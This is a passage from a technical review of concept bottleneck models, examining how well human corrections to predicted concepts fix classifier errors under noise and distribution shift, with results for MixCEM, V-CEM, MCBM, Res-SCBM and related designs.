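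Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reran the test in 2025 with all 112 bird concepts and again with only 22. When all 22 were corrected, IntCEM was more than 10 points less accurate than MixCEM on the shuffled backgrounds. However, IntCEM was the only existing design that stayed above the reference classifier throughout both tests. Even the plain CBM, which has no bypass, fell below it at some point. By that standard, the shuffled backgrounds did not poison IntCEM's corrections, although noise did on CUB-Incomplete.

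With the full concept set and no corrections, the CBM, the ProbCBM and the hybrid CBM were all more accurate than MixCEM on the shuffled backgrounds. The researchers suggest that representations shared by all inputs force a model to learn features that work regardless of the background. This could explain the results for the CBM and the ProbCBM, but it fits the hybrid CBM poorly because its 50 unlabelled units can encode the background.

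People can also respond to misleading associations by editing the model instead of the concepts of one image. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a test of this approach in which most training photographs of beds contained cats and the test photographs contained dogs. When the experimenters set the misleading concepts for the affected class to zero in the trained model, the accuracy of a linear CBM collapsed. This edit removed concepts that the label predictor had learned to use, whereas a person who corrects "cat" supplies the true value for one photograph, so the result does not show that corrections fail under such a shift.

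### New varieties of a known feature

A shift can also introduce a feature that none of the model's concepts describe. In *Measuring What Matters*, robots belong to one of two types, depending partly on whether their feet are pointed or flat. The feet come in ten shapes. Training covered six, each with its own concept, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four.

For a robot with an unfamiliar foot, the true answer to all six foot concepts is "no", so a person can enter every answer without telling the model whether the foot is pointed. With every concept corrected, the CBM was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. With a concept set that recorded whether the foot was pointed, the figures were 91% and 93%. The problem was therefore the choice of concepts, not how the model processed corrections.

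A CEM could in principle get the missing shape from the image. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the CEM's foot vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet, and it distinguished pointed from flat feet with about 99% accuracy on other robots with the same foot shapes. When they trained the classifier on familiar feet and tested it on unfamiliar ones, its accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% over four training runs. The vectors therefore contained the shape, but in a form that a predictor trained on familiar robots often could not use.

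The CEM's own label predictor had the same difficulty. For familiar feet, changing from a flat foot to a pointed one moved its score for one robot type by 7.6 to 13.3 units. For unfamiliar feet, the change was 0.1 to 7.7 units, and it was smaller in every run. This directly supports one part of the proposed mechanism, that a label predictor may be unable to use leaked information once it takes an unfamiliar form. However, the measurements come from uncorrected models on a synthetic task, and they show the loss of a useful signal more than a harmful signal overriding a person's correction.

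The CEM was more accurate than the CBM both before and after the corrections. Across all the test robots, correcting every concept that the procedure selected raised the CEM's accuracy from 85.8% to 87.6% and the CBM's from 77.6% to 85.7%. The CEM gained less, but it had less room to improve. Neither overtook an ordinary network, which was right about 88% of the time without any corrections.

### Larger vision and language models

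The main 2025 experiments used image networks with 18 or 34 layers and a small language model, all old by late-2026 standards. A limited search found no study that corrects individual concepts on unfamiliar inputs in a model built on a large language or vision-language model. The closest is *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, which used the image model DINOv2-base and the language model Flan-T5-large, both with under a billion parameters. In its tests, a vector-based design again struggled to recover under noise.

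*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tested three concept bottleneck models built on CLIP with corrupted images, but without human corrections. The corruption left the direction of CLIP's overall image representation largely unchanged but almost completely reordered the concept scores. If that holds more widely, people would have many concepts to correct in such models, and a side channel that reads CLIP's representation directly might be more stable than those in the ResNet experiments. But a small change in a representation can still alter the predicted label, and the study covers only one version of CLIP and two datasets.

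Other studies test corrections without distribution shift. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that raising the scores of concepts known to be present improved accuracy on the standard ImageNet and CUB test sets. Accuracy was substantially lower when the researchers scrambled which concept each label referred to, so the gain depended on the meaning of the concepts. The model in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes a caption for an image and predicts the class from the caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. But the researchers took that concept from a ranked list for the correct class, so choosing it required knowing the answer, an advantage that a person correcting a visible feature would not have.

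## Can a model discard input information when the input is unfamiliar?

A model could in principle use information from the photograph only when the photograph is familiar. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM) to do this. MixCEM stores part of each concept's vector as a constant and computes the rest from the photograph. It shrinks the computed part when it is unsure whether the concept is present.

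### A constant part and a computed part

For each concept i, MixCEM learns two global embeddings, c̄_i+ for "present" and c̄_i− for "absent", which are the same for every photograph. It also computes two residual embeddings, r_i+(x) and r_i−(x), by passing the output of the image network through one linear layer each. Its designers compare the global embedding to a prior belief about what the concept implies, and the residual to evidence from the particular photograph. A prediction takes four steps:

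1. The model adds each residual to its global embedding. A scoring function, which all concepts share, reads the two sums and returns the probability p_i that the concept is present.
2. The model computes the entropy H(p_i), which is 1 for a prediction of 50% and 0 for complete certainty. It multiplies both residuals by 1 − H(p_i), the gate.
3. It adds the shrunken residuals to the global embeddings, which gives c_i+ = c̄_i+ + (1 − H(p_i)) r_i+(x), and likewise for "absent".
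4. It mixes the two vectors in the proportions p_i and 1 − p_i, as a CEM does. A linear layer then predicts the label from all the mixtures.

A person's correction replaces p_i with 1 or 0. The paper describes this replacement only for the mixing in step 4, which implies that the gate still uses the entropy of the original prediction, though the paper doesn't state this explicitly. If the gate used the corrected value, which has zero entropy, every correction would open the gate fully and admit the whole residual.

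Suppose a person has corrected every concept, and let a star mark the vector that each answer selects. With W_i for the weights that a class gives to concept i's vector, as before, the score of that class is

score = b + Σ_i W_i · c̄_i* + Σ_i (1 − H(p_i)) W_i · r_i*(x)

The terms before the second sum depend only on the person's answers, as in a fully corrected CBM. The second sum is the photograph's remaining contribution. A CEM's score can be split the same way, but only by computing the average vectors afterwards. MixCEM keeps the two parts separate, so its designers could train each one differently.

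### When the gate protects a correction

In the earlier example with classes A and B, the corrected concept gave a score of +2, but a residual of −3 changed the label from A to B. With the gate, the result depends on the model's confidence in its original concept prediction.

| Confidence in the original concept prediction | Gate, 1 − H | Residual after the gate | Corrected score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
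| 50% | 0 | 0 | +2 | A |
| 90% | 0.53 | −1.6 | +0.4 | A |
| 99% | 0.92 | −2.8 | −0.8 | B |

In this example, the correction fails once the model's confidence exceeds about 94%, whether or not its prediction is right, because entropy is the same for a probability of 1% as for 99%. If the model gives a striped animal a 1% probability of having stripes, a person's correction puts the right global embedding in place, but the gate still lets through 92% of the residual.

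A second weakness is that the model computes p_i from the full-size residuals, before the gate acts on them. Apart from the final sigmoid, the scoring function is a weighted sum, so a residual ten times as large usually shifts the concept score ten times as far. A score far from zero means near-certainty, so an extreme residual, which most needs shrinking, can keep its own gate open.

Entropy is high when an image lies near the boundary between "present" and "absent", but an image can be far from the training data without lying near that boundary. The designers chose entropy as the signal because concept predictions became less certain overall on noisy bird photographs, but many of those predictions could still have been confident. The gate can also shrink the residual when it shouldn't. If a branch hides half of a bird's breast in an otherwise ordinary photograph, the model may be unsure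 of the breast colour and shrink a residual that held useful information about the species.

To reduce overconfidence, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues calibrate the concept probabilities after training with Platt scaling. They freeze the rest of the model and fit two numbers per concept, a_i and b_i, on validation images. The new probability is σ(a_i z_i + b_i), where z_i is the original concept score. With a_i = 0.5 and b_i = 0, the probability for a score of 4.6 drops from 99% to 91%. That lowers the gate from 0.92 to 0.56 and raises the corrected score in the example from −0.8 to +0.3, which makes the label right again. But because the validation images come from the same distribution as the training images, calibration corrects overconfidence on familiar photographs and may not correct it on noisy ones.

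### Training the constant part to stand alone

MixCEM minimises a loss with three terms:

loss = label error + λ_c × concept error + λ_p × label error from the global embeddings alone

A jointly trained CBM already has the first two. For the third, the model selects the global embeddings that match the true concept values and predicts the label from these alone, without any residuals. This directly trains the constant part of the score. In effect, the label predictor f is trained on an image whose concepts have all been corrected and which adds no other information. A CEM gets no such training, since its vectors always come from an image.

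The paper derives this loss from a probabilistic model by maximum likelihood. However, the third term comes from what the paper calls a practical assumption, so the derivation does not establish that the term is needed, and the experiments have to test that.

Two other routines make f less dependent on the residuals. RandInt, which CEMs also use, makes random corrections during training. Residual dropout sets each concept's residual to zero with probability p_drop during training. At test time, the model draws 50 versions of the bottleneck, drops different residuals in each, and averages the predictions.

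How much this removes depends heavily on p_drop. On CelebA, tuning selected 0.9, so all six concepts' residuals drop out in 53% (0.9⁶) of the versions. Once all six concepts have been corrected, more than half of the predictions being averaged therefore use no information from the photograph, whatever the gate does. On CUB-Incomplete, tuning selected 0.1, so about 20 of the 22 residuals remain in a typical version.

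The extra machinery adds little time at inference. MixCEM took 1.50 milliseconds per bird photograph, compared with 1.44 for a CEM and 5.69 for a ProbCBM, which also averages 50 samples. When training on the full set of bird concepts, MixCEM took 50 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for a CEM.

### Accuracy on noisy images

The table shows MixCEM's percentage label accuracy under the same salt-and-pepper noise as before. The last two columns show accuracy on noisy images, averaged over the whole intervention curve, for MixCEM and for the best of the seven existing designs.

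| Task | Clean, no corrections | Noisy, all concepts corrected | Noisy average, MixCEM | Noisy average, best other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.5 | 99.9 | 82.2 | 80.2 (IntCEM) |
| CUB-Incomplete | 74.5 | 90.4 | 54.5 | 43.3 (IntCEM) |
| AwA2 | 89.9 | 100.0 | 77.2 | 75.4 (post-hoc CBM) |
| AwA2-Incomplete | 88.7 | 83.7 | 53.1 | 49.1 (post-hoc CBM with residual) |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6 | 88.9 | 68.5 | 71.3 (CBM) |
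| CelebA | 35.6 | 62.5 | 32.0 | 32.6 (ProbCBM) |

MixCEM beat the CEM by very large margins where the CEM did worst. On noisy AwA2 images with every concept corrected, it was 55 points ahead. On AwA2-Incomplete, it led the CEM by 48 points and the IntCEM by 41. On clean, uncorrected images, it was never more than 1.5 points behind the CEM.

On noisy AwA2-Incomplete images, MixCEM beat the reference classifier by about seven points, a larger margin than on CUB-Incomplete. The gate therefore can't have been fully shut on those images, and on balance the model benefited from the residual information that got through. MixCEM evidently limits the image's influence under noise but doesn't eliminate it.

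Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues draw the same conclusion for CelebA, where MixCEM beat the reference by almost eight points. But ProbCBM did slightly better than MixCEM using only the concept answers, so the reference is too low there and the inference is weak.

The paper also states that MixCEM has the largest area under the curve on every task, clean or noisy, but its results table shows exceptions. ProbCBM has a small lead on noisy CelebA, within the margin of error. The plain CBM leads on noisy CIFAR-10 by more than the margin of error, and it is ahead at every tabulated share of corrected concepts, from none to all.

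CIFAR-10 is also where MixCEM fell furthest short of the reference classifier, and so of bounded intervenability.

| CIFAR-10 concepts corrected | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixCEM, noisy images | 48.8 | 67.6 | 77.5 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| Reference classifier | 63.9 | 81.9 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 91.3 |

On CelebA, MixCEM fell short by 2, 8 and 5 points with 40%, 60% and 80% of the concepts corrected. The researchers blame errors in the concept labels, which make the concepts hard to learn in both datasets. This is plausibly part of the explanation, since a CBM also falls below the reference on noisy CIFAR-10. But the CBM learned from the same faulty labels and still did better than MixCEM.

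The weight on the global-embedding loss, λ_p, may be another cause. Its tuned value was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for every other task. A smaller weight gives the constant part of the score less training, and the resulting harm would hardly show on clean validation images. Retraining the CIFAR-10 model with λ_p at 1 would test this.

MixCEM needs corrections to recover. Without them, it correctly classified only 12% of the noisy CUB-Incomplete birds, though this was the best result of any design. At half the noise level, its accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for a CEM. At noise levels above 10%, its uncorrected accuracy was about the same as that of the other designs, but it still gained more from corrections.

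### House numbers and shuffled backgrounds

MixCEM also performed better than the other models when the researchers replaced handwritten digits with photographed house numbers. With all five labelled digits corrected, its ROC-AUC was about 3 points higher than that of ProbCBM, which outperformed the CEM and the IntCEM.

The gate should work less well on TravelingBirds because the dataset's misleading backgrounds are familiar. They shouldn't make the model's prediction of a bird's breast colour much less certain, so the residual may pass at nearly full size. Yet MixCEM stayed more accurate than the reference classifier throughout, with both 112 and 22 concepts, and with 22 it was more accurate than every other design. The gate probably contributed little to this, so the training of the global embeddings is the better explanation.

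### Which component does the work?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied MixCEM's settings one at a time, mostly on CUB-Incomplete with a quarter of the training images. The weight on the global-embedding loss, λ_p, had the clearest effect. When it was small, corrections raised accuracy less on both clean and noisy images. Results were stable when it was about 1 or higher.

The other components helped less consistently. On CUB-Incomplete, a model without residual dropout still responded very well to corrections, but on CelebA dropout helped a lot under noise. Platt scaling helped on the noisy versions of CUB-Incomplete and AwA2-Incomplete and hurt only on CelebA, where tuning had switched it off. Random training corrections improved MixCEM much less than they improve a CEM, which makes sense if the loss on global embeddings already trains f to use true concept values.

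Surprisingly, corrections still raised accuracy substantially on both clean and noisy images when λ_c was set to zero, which removes the concept error from the loss. The researchers take this as further evidence that the loss on global embeddings prepares a model for corrections. That loss uses the true concept values to pick the embeddings, so c̄_i+ comes to encode what a concept's presence implies for the label even if the model never learns to detect the concept.

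The result also matters for the gate, which is supposed to work by detecting uncertainty about the concept. With no concept error in the loss, only the label error shapes p_i, and the concept predictions did get worse when λ_c was very low. The entropy of a poor concept prediction is not a good guide to whether an image is unfamiliar. In the extreme case where the scores held no information about the concept, Platt scaling would do best by giving every image the concept's overall frequency. For a concept present in a tenth of the images, the gate would then be 0.53 for every image, clean or noisy, and would scale down the residual by the same factor each time.

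So corrections can work under noise even when the gate has little information to use. In the example, suppose the third loss term has trained the constant part of the score up to +4 instead of +2. A residual of −3 would then leave a score of +1 even with the gate wide open, and the label would be right. Good global embeddings also make the residuals less necessary for classifying the training images, so f is less likely to learn large weights for them. This protection is limited because global embeddings cannot separate two species that share every concept.

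The gate may still help. The benefit from calibration is evidence for this, because calibration changes the probabilities that the gate depends on. But calibration also changes how the model mixes the vectors of uncorrected concepts, which could account for part of the benefit. The published ablations cover both loss weights, dropout, calibration and training corrections, but not the most direct test, which would hold the gate at 1 for every image and leave everything else unchanged. Until someone runs that test, the loss on global embeddings is the better-supported explanation for MixCEM's results, and the gate's contribution is unknown.

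### Learning which concepts to correct

MixCEM's curves show results when concepts are corrected in random order. Because MixCEM represents concepts as vectors, it can also use IntCEM's training procedure, which learns a policy for choosing the next concept to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues called this combination MixIntCEM and tested it on the full and incomplete bird tasks without tuning its settings.

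With corrections in random order, MixIntCEM behaved almost identically to MixCEM on clean and noisy photographs. When corrections followed its own policy, it improved much faster, which helps a person with time for only a few corrections. It also had the best curves of any model tested on noisy images, which is a little surprising because the policy had learned from clean ones. On clean images with the complete concept set, an IntCEM using its own policy did better than MixIntCEM. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' released code, MixCEM learns no policy by default, which avoids the need to simulate series of corrections during training.

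### What MixCEM leaves unsolved

The researchers list MixCEM's additional parameters and settings among its limitations. The parameters are a minor burden because, with 112 concepts and 16 entries per vector, the global embeddings add only 3,584 to a network that has millions. Tuning the settings takes more effort, though the researchers recommend defaults of 1 for λ_p, 0.5 for p_drop and 30 calibration rounds.

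A more serious limitation is that corrections don't fully recover the accuracy lost to noise when the concept set is incomplete. On both CelebA and CUB-Incomplete, a fully corrected MixCEM was still several points less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. The model can't identify which parts of a residual the noise has corrupted. Its gate multiplies the whole vector by one number, so intact information, such as leg colour, shrinks along with everything else.

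If noise also hides a concept from the person, the concept's probability and residual stay as the network computed them. The researchers leave open how a model could block harmful leakage without being told the concept's true value.

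## Can concept representations be made to depend on the concepts alone?

MixCEM keeps some information from the photograph after a correction and is meant to limit the harm that information can do. De Santis and colleagues designed the variational concept embedding model (V-CEM) to delete it instead. Like a CEM, V-CEM computes a vector for each concept from the input, but training pulls each vector towards a constant that depends only on whether the concept is present. A correction replaces the vector with that constant.

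### The model behind V-CEM

V-CEM starts from an assumption about how the data arise. The input x determines the concepts c, the concepts alone determine the embeddings e, and the embeddings determine the label y:

p(x, c, e, y) = p(x) p(c | x) p(e | c) p(y | e)

A CEM differs in one factor, p(e | c, x), which makes its embeddings depend on the input x as well as the concepts c. For each concept j, V-CEM learns two centres, μ_j+ for "present" and μ_j− for "absent". These embeddings are the same for every input. Under p(e | c), a concept's embedding is a random vector scattered around the matching centre, with a variance of 1 in every entry.

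A model that drew its vectors from p(e | c) would have no information about the input beyond the concepts, so its predictions could be no more accurate than the concepts allow. V-CEM therefore uses p(e | c) as a prior and draws the vectors from an approximate posterior, q(e | x, c). A neural network computes the mean and variance of q from the input and the concept predictions.

Training should make the observed concepts and labels as probable as possible, but the exact probability p(c, y | x) is an average over every possible embedding. De Santis and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead. They rewrite the average as one over embeddings drawn from q, then use the fact that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

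log p(c, y | x) ≥ log p(c | x) + E_q[log p(y | e)] − KL(q(e | x, c) ‖ p(e | c))

The first term on the right rewards accurate concept predictions, and the second rewards accurate labels. The KL divergence measures how far q is from the prior, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Since both are normal distributions, it has an exact formula:

KL = ½ Σ_j [ ‖μ̂_j − μ_j‖² + Σ_z (σ_jz² − 1 − ln σ_jz²) ]

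Here μ̂_j is the mean that the network computes for concept j, μ_j is the centre for that concept's value, and σ_jz² is the variance of entry z. The squared distance pulls each vector towards its centre. The other part is smallest when the variance is 1, so it also penalises the network for shrinking the random scatter to make small differences between vectors readable.

In the training loss, the label error has a weight λ_t of 0.1 and the KL term a weight λ_p of 0.05. (MixCEM's λ_p is a different weight with the same name.)

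### How much of the input the penalty lets through

The average KL divergence is at least I(E; X | C), the information that the embeddings hold about the input beyond the concepts. This leaked information can lower the label error by at most the amount leaked. Under the published formula, an ideally trained V-CEM therefore benefits from leakage only when λ_p is smaller than λ_t. With λ_p = 0.05 and λ_t = 0.1, some leakage can still reduce the training loss.

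Suppose two equally common species share every concept and differ only in leg colour. To tell them apart, the network can shift one entry of a vector up for yellow legs and down for grey ones. A shift of 2 units adds a penalty of 2, or 0.1 after weighting. Telling the species apart lowers the label error by at most 0.69, or 0.07 after weighting, which is less than the penalty. A shift of 1 unit adds a penalty of only 0.025 after weighting. It reveals the leg colour 84% of the time and lowers the weighted label error by about 0.034, so training would favour it. The penalty therefore reduces the extra information but does not eliminate it.

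### What a correction replaces

When a person answers "yes" for "red breast", the model replaces that concept's vector with μ+, as in ProbCBM, so the vector no longer carries any information from the input. Random corrections during training prepare the label predictor f for such replacements.

Correcting one concept leaves the vectors for the others unchanged. If a person corrects three of seven concepts, f receives three constants and four vectors computed from the input. During training, the penalty kept such vectors near their centres, but it acted only on clean examples, so the network may not place a vector near either centre when the image is noisy. V-CEM removes all dependence on the input only when a person has corrected every concept.

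This affects how to interpret the tests. De Santis and colleagues corrected only a model's mistakes, so the other vectors stayed noisy throughout.

### V-CEM's results

The table shows label accuracy on clean data, in per cent, with no corrections.

| Model | MNIST odd/even | MNIST addition | CelebA | CEBaB | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-CEM | 98.91 | 73.12 | 64.49 | 79.62 | 87.94 |
| CEM | 98.75 | 69.84 | 64.49 | 80.12 | 86.79 |
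| CBM, two-layer label predictor | 98.82 | 68.63 | 51.01 | 72.51 | 86.48 |
| Ordinary network | 98.56 | 67.59 | 64.66 | 80.20 | 86.98 |

V-CEM was at least as accurate as the CEM on every task except the restaurant reviews in CEBaB, where the half-point gap is within the margin of error. Its advantage was clearest on addition, where the concepts are the two digits. These fully determine the sum, so a model loses no useful information by discarding the rest of the image.

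On CelebA, V-CEM tied with the CEM and beat the CBM by 13 points, so its uncorrected vectors must have carried information about the face that the seven concepts lack. Its CRC scores, which measure how tightly the vectors cluster by concept, support this. V-CEM scored 0.98 on odd and even digits and 0.85 on addition, not far below the CBMs. On CelebA it scored 0.41, much closer to the CEM's 0.32 than to the CBM's 0.73. Its scores on the restaurant and film reviews, 0.59 and 0.67, fell in between but were closer to the CBMs' scores.

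When the experimenters added noise and corrected the resulting mistakes, V-CEM's accuracy rose much as a CBM's did, while the CEM's barely changed. Both V-CEM and ProbCBM use the constants, so these cannot explain V-CEM's lead over ProbCBM in these tests. The pull towards the centres may have made V-CEM's uncorrected vectors less harmful, but ProbCBM's default settings may also have made it perform worse.

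De Santis and colleagues also varied λ_p. At zero, the model behaved like a CEM, with high accuracy on clean data and a weak response to corrections under noise. As λ_p rose, clean accuracy fell and the response to corrections grew stronger, until the model resembled a CBM. They chose 0.05 as a compromise. A developer with only clean data would see the drop in accuracy but not the stronger response under noise, and might set λ_p too low.

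De Santis and colleagues tested V-CEM only on random noise, and they note that it cannot recognise an unfamiliar input. In MixCEM, the uncertainty of the concept predictions is an imperfect signal that an input is unfamiliar. Neither model's designers compared it with the other.

### Penalties on ordinary concept values

Almudévar and colleagues arrived at almost the same penalty as V-CEM while trying to fix the plain CBM. Their minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM) usually keeps one number per yes-or-no concept and penalises I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that number carries about the input beyond the concept's value. In practice, the penalty is the squared distance between the number and a fixed target, 3 for a concept that is present and −3 for one that is absent. A weight, γ, sets the penalty's strength.

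A correction inserts the same target, 3 or −3. Because f has trained on values scattered around these targets, it doesn't need the percentile workaround used in CBMs that pass scores. Once every concept is corrected, a plain CBM's bottleneck is just as constant as an MCBM's, so the penalty instead affects the uncorrected units and how well f uses the inserted values.

In the tests, the experimenters deliberately left out concepts that helped to determine the label. The table shows label accuracy before any correction.

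| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 99.9 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 91.1 |
| MCBM, low γ | 92.7 | 100.0 | 72.4 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
| MCBM, medium γ | 46.0 | 32.2 | 70.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| MCBM, high γ | 24.9 | 30.1 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 88.7 |

On the two sets of generated images, MPI3D and Shapes3D, the strongest penalty cut the measured surplus information to zero, and accuracy fell sharply to roughly what the concepts alone allow. At the lowest setting on Shapes3D, the surplus was 2.5% of the uncertainty about the unlabelled properties, yet the model named every shape correctly, so a small measured leak can evidently contain all the information needed to predict the label.

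The surplus was harder to remove for photographs, falling only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10 at the highest γ. Almudévar and colleagues concede that removing it completely remains difficult for highly varied data.

On familiar CIFAR-10 and CUB images, MCBMs with low or medium γ gained the most from corrections, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. The experiments did not test corrections on unfamiliar inputs, where the MCBM penalty has the same limitation as V-CEM's because it constrains the encoder only on training images.

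*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* proposes a broader penalty, on all the information that the concept representation holds about the input. This total has two parts, the information about the true concepts and the surplus:

I(X; Ĉ) = I(C; Ĉ) + I(X; Ĉ | C)

Here C stands for the true concepts and Ĉ for the model's representation of them. The penalty tends to reduce both parts, so training must also minimize the ordinary concept error to preserve the useful one. The researchers added two versions of the penalty to six kinds of concept-based model. One version uses a bound on the information, and the other estimates it directly.

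On birds, the penalties raised the accuracy of a jointly trained CBM from 70.8% to about 72.7%. They raised the accuracy of an IntCEM from 75.9% to 77.8% with the bound and 77.3% with the estimate. They also improved the response to corrections. The CBM's average accuracy over the intervention curve rose from 54.4% to 65.6% with the bound and 64.6% with the estimate. On animals, this average rose from 84.8% to about 92%.

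However, the reason for these gains is uncertain. When the researchers estimated the information in each model, they found that plain CBMs had compressed the input more than the penalised ones. They suggest that plain CBMs discard useful features along with the noise. If so, the penalty changes which information a model keeps, rather than simply reducing the amount.

The researchers also replaced some bird concepts with random ones. With 64 random concepts, the advantage disappeared, and the penalised models averaged 30.5% and 29.3% over the curve, compared with 32.1% for the plain CBM. This tests a bad concept set rather than unfamiliar photographs, because all the images came from the familiar distribution. An IntCEM under noise has a further problem, because a correction still selects a vector computed from the image.

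### Grouping the features behind each concept

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) changed an earlier stage of the network. An image network detects visual patterns with many small units called filters, and the filters that support "red breast" may also respond to the background. The researchers added a training term that sorts the filters into 16 groups, so that filters respond similarly to others in their group and differently from those in other groups. They call a CBM trained this way a latent decoupled concept bottleneck model (LDCBM).

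Two scores measure the result. Group coherence is high when the filters in a group respond mainly to one concept, and concept coverage is high when most of the filters relevant to a concept sit in a single group. The concept integrity score is the square root of the two scores' product. On birds it was 0.617 for the LDCBM, 0.500 for a plain CBM and 0.362 for a CEM. The LDCBM also scored highest on animals and faces, by smaller margins.

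Huang and colleagues masked the backgrounds of pictures to test whether such grouping reduces reliance on irrelevant parts of the image. The LDCBM lost the smallest share of its label accuracy.

| Share of label accuracy lost | CUB | AwA2 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 44.9% | 40.0% | 41.3% |
| CEM | 48.5% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| LDCBM | 41.5% | 28.6% | 30.4% |

Masking the background does shift the input distribution, but the experimenters corrected concepts only on ordinary images. Accurate corrections helped the LDCBM more than they helped the CEM, and almost as much as they helped the plain CBM. Wrong corrections also hurt the LDCBM more than the CEM. These differences from the CEM don't show that grouping makes corrections more effective, because the LDCBM and the CBM both pass one number per concept and the CEM does not.

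Each result comes from a single training run, and Huang and colleagues describe the link between integrity and behaviour only as an association. The grouping also does not limit how much information about the input the concept values contain. It may make concept predictions less fragile, leaving people with fewer mistakes to correct.

### Letting the input choose among a few rules

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* limits the input's influence by design instead of by a penalty. The model learns a small number M of experts, each a separate formula that predicts the label from the concepts. A selector reads the input and picks one:

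p(y, c | x) = p(c | x) Σ_m p(m | x) p(y | c, t_m)

Here t_m is the formula of expert m. In one version, the experts are weighted sums, like an ordinary CBM's label predictor. In another, a search procedure builds them from operations the user allows, such as multiplication or sine.

After a person has corrected every concept, the selector still depends on the input, but it can only choose among M formulas. That choice amounts to one bit of information with two experts and about 2.3 bits with five. By contrast, a CEM with 22 concepts and 16 entries per vector passes on 352 numbers that the image can influence.

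One bit can raise accuracy substantially. On AwA2-Incomplete, the weighted-sum version's accuracy rose from 74.2% with one expert to 97.3% with two, close to a CEM's 97.4%. Most of the animals that share all their concept values with another animal must therefore share them with only one. On CUB-Incomplete, where more species have the same concept values, accuracy rose from 54.6% with one expert to 68.4% with two, but only to 69.1% with five. The CEM reached 77.7%.

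The researchers tested corrections under heavy noise by mixing each input half and half with random numbers. They used only tasks with a numerical answer and a known formula. In one, an image shows two digits and an arithmetic operator, and the model must give the result. The digits are concepts but the operator is not, so the selector has to read it from the image. Suppose the image shows 3 + 4 and a person has corrected both digits. With one expert per operation, noise might lead the selector to choose multiplication, so that the model answers 12 instead of 7, but the model can only give one of the four experts' answers.

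For comparison, the researchers tested a model that computes a new set of weights for every input. Under the same noise, its average error was around 100 before any correction, and it recovered poorly even when every concept was corrected. Experts whose formulas matched the true rule, or came close to it, recovered well. The experiment supports two explanations: having few experts limits the damage from noise, and the right formula makes better use of true concept values.

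For birds and animals, they used a milder mix with 10% noise instead of the heavy-noise test, and the weighted-sum version responded best among the models whose rules a person can inspect in full. Heavier noise could expose a weakness there, because each expert trains on the images that the selector sends it. An expert that has rarely received zebras may get a zebra wrong even when "stripes" and the other concepts are right. Limiting the selector to one bit limits how many answers noise can produce, but doesn't ensure that a wrong answer is close to the right one.

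### Letting a correction update the leftover information

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep an unlabelled side channel, as a hybrid CBM does, but let corrections change it. Their model, the Res-SCBM, predicts a score for each concept and for each of 20 residual units. It treats all these scores as draws from one joint normal distribution, whose covariances describe how they vary together. When a person corrects every concept, the average residual scores become

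new μ_r = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c* − μ_c)

where μ_c and μ_r are the original average scores of the concepts and the residuals, z_c* holds the corrected concept scores, and the Σ terms hold the covariances.

For example, suppose a residual unit represents yellow legs. Its score is −1 (a probability of 27%), and the score for "red breast" is −2. A person answers "yes" for "red breast", which raises that score to 3. If the covariances imply that the residual score rises by 0.4 for each unit of the concept score, the residual score rises by 2, and the probability of yellow legs becomes 73%. In a hybrid CBM, it would have stayed at 27%. Verghese and colleagues define the harm of a correction with the residual held fixed, so their findings on hybrid CBMs don't apply directly to this design.

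The training loss includes the label error after a full set of corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such a term is needed because no property of the representation alone can ensure that corrections work.

Before any correction, the Res-SCBM was 68.2% accurate on clean CUB-Incomplete images, compared with 64.8% for a CEM and 47.9% for a hard CBM. On AwA2-Incomplete it scored 91.8%, level with the CEM and 23 points above the hard CBM. With all 22 bird concepts corrected, it passed 90%, above the 84.9% that a linear classifier achieved from the true concepts alone. But on the full set of animal concepts, it was less accurate than the corresponding classifier, even on familiar images with every concept corrected.

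Marcou and colleagues then enlarged the side channel from 20 units to 500. Corrections barely changed label accuracy in the model without the extra loss term, while the model with it responded about as well as it had with 20 units. Both versions update the residual units after a correction, so updating them is evidently not enough to keep a model correctable. The researchers did not test a version with the extra loss and fixed residuals, so the comparison doesn't show how much the updates contribute.

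They also tested only familiar images. On an unfamiliar one, the network would compute the residual scores and the covariances from the same disturbed input, so the update could be wrong. The model turns each residual score into a 0 or 1 before f receives it, which may limit the harm by ruling out the extreme values that noise can produce in a CEM. However, the extra loss always includes residuals computed from a training image, whereas MixCEM's comparable loss leaves the residuals out so that f learns to work without them.

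### What each method gives up when concepts are missing

The methods differ in whether, and at what point, they stop distinguishing species that share every labelled concept. The table describes what still depends on the input after the person has corrected every concept.

| Method | What still depends on the input | Cost of an incomplete concept set | Corrections tested on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
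| V-CEM | Nothing | Extra information is lost as corrections accumulate | Random noise only |
| MCBM | Nothing | Accuracy falls even before corrections as γ rises | No |
| Information-bottleneck penalty | Nothing in a CBM, the chosen vectors in an IntCEM | Leakage rises again | No |
| LDCBM | Nothing | Unknown | No |
| Mixture of experts | The choice of expert | Species stay confused if too many share their concepts | Random noise, heavy only on numerical tasks |
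| Res-SCBM | The residual units | Little on familiar images | No |

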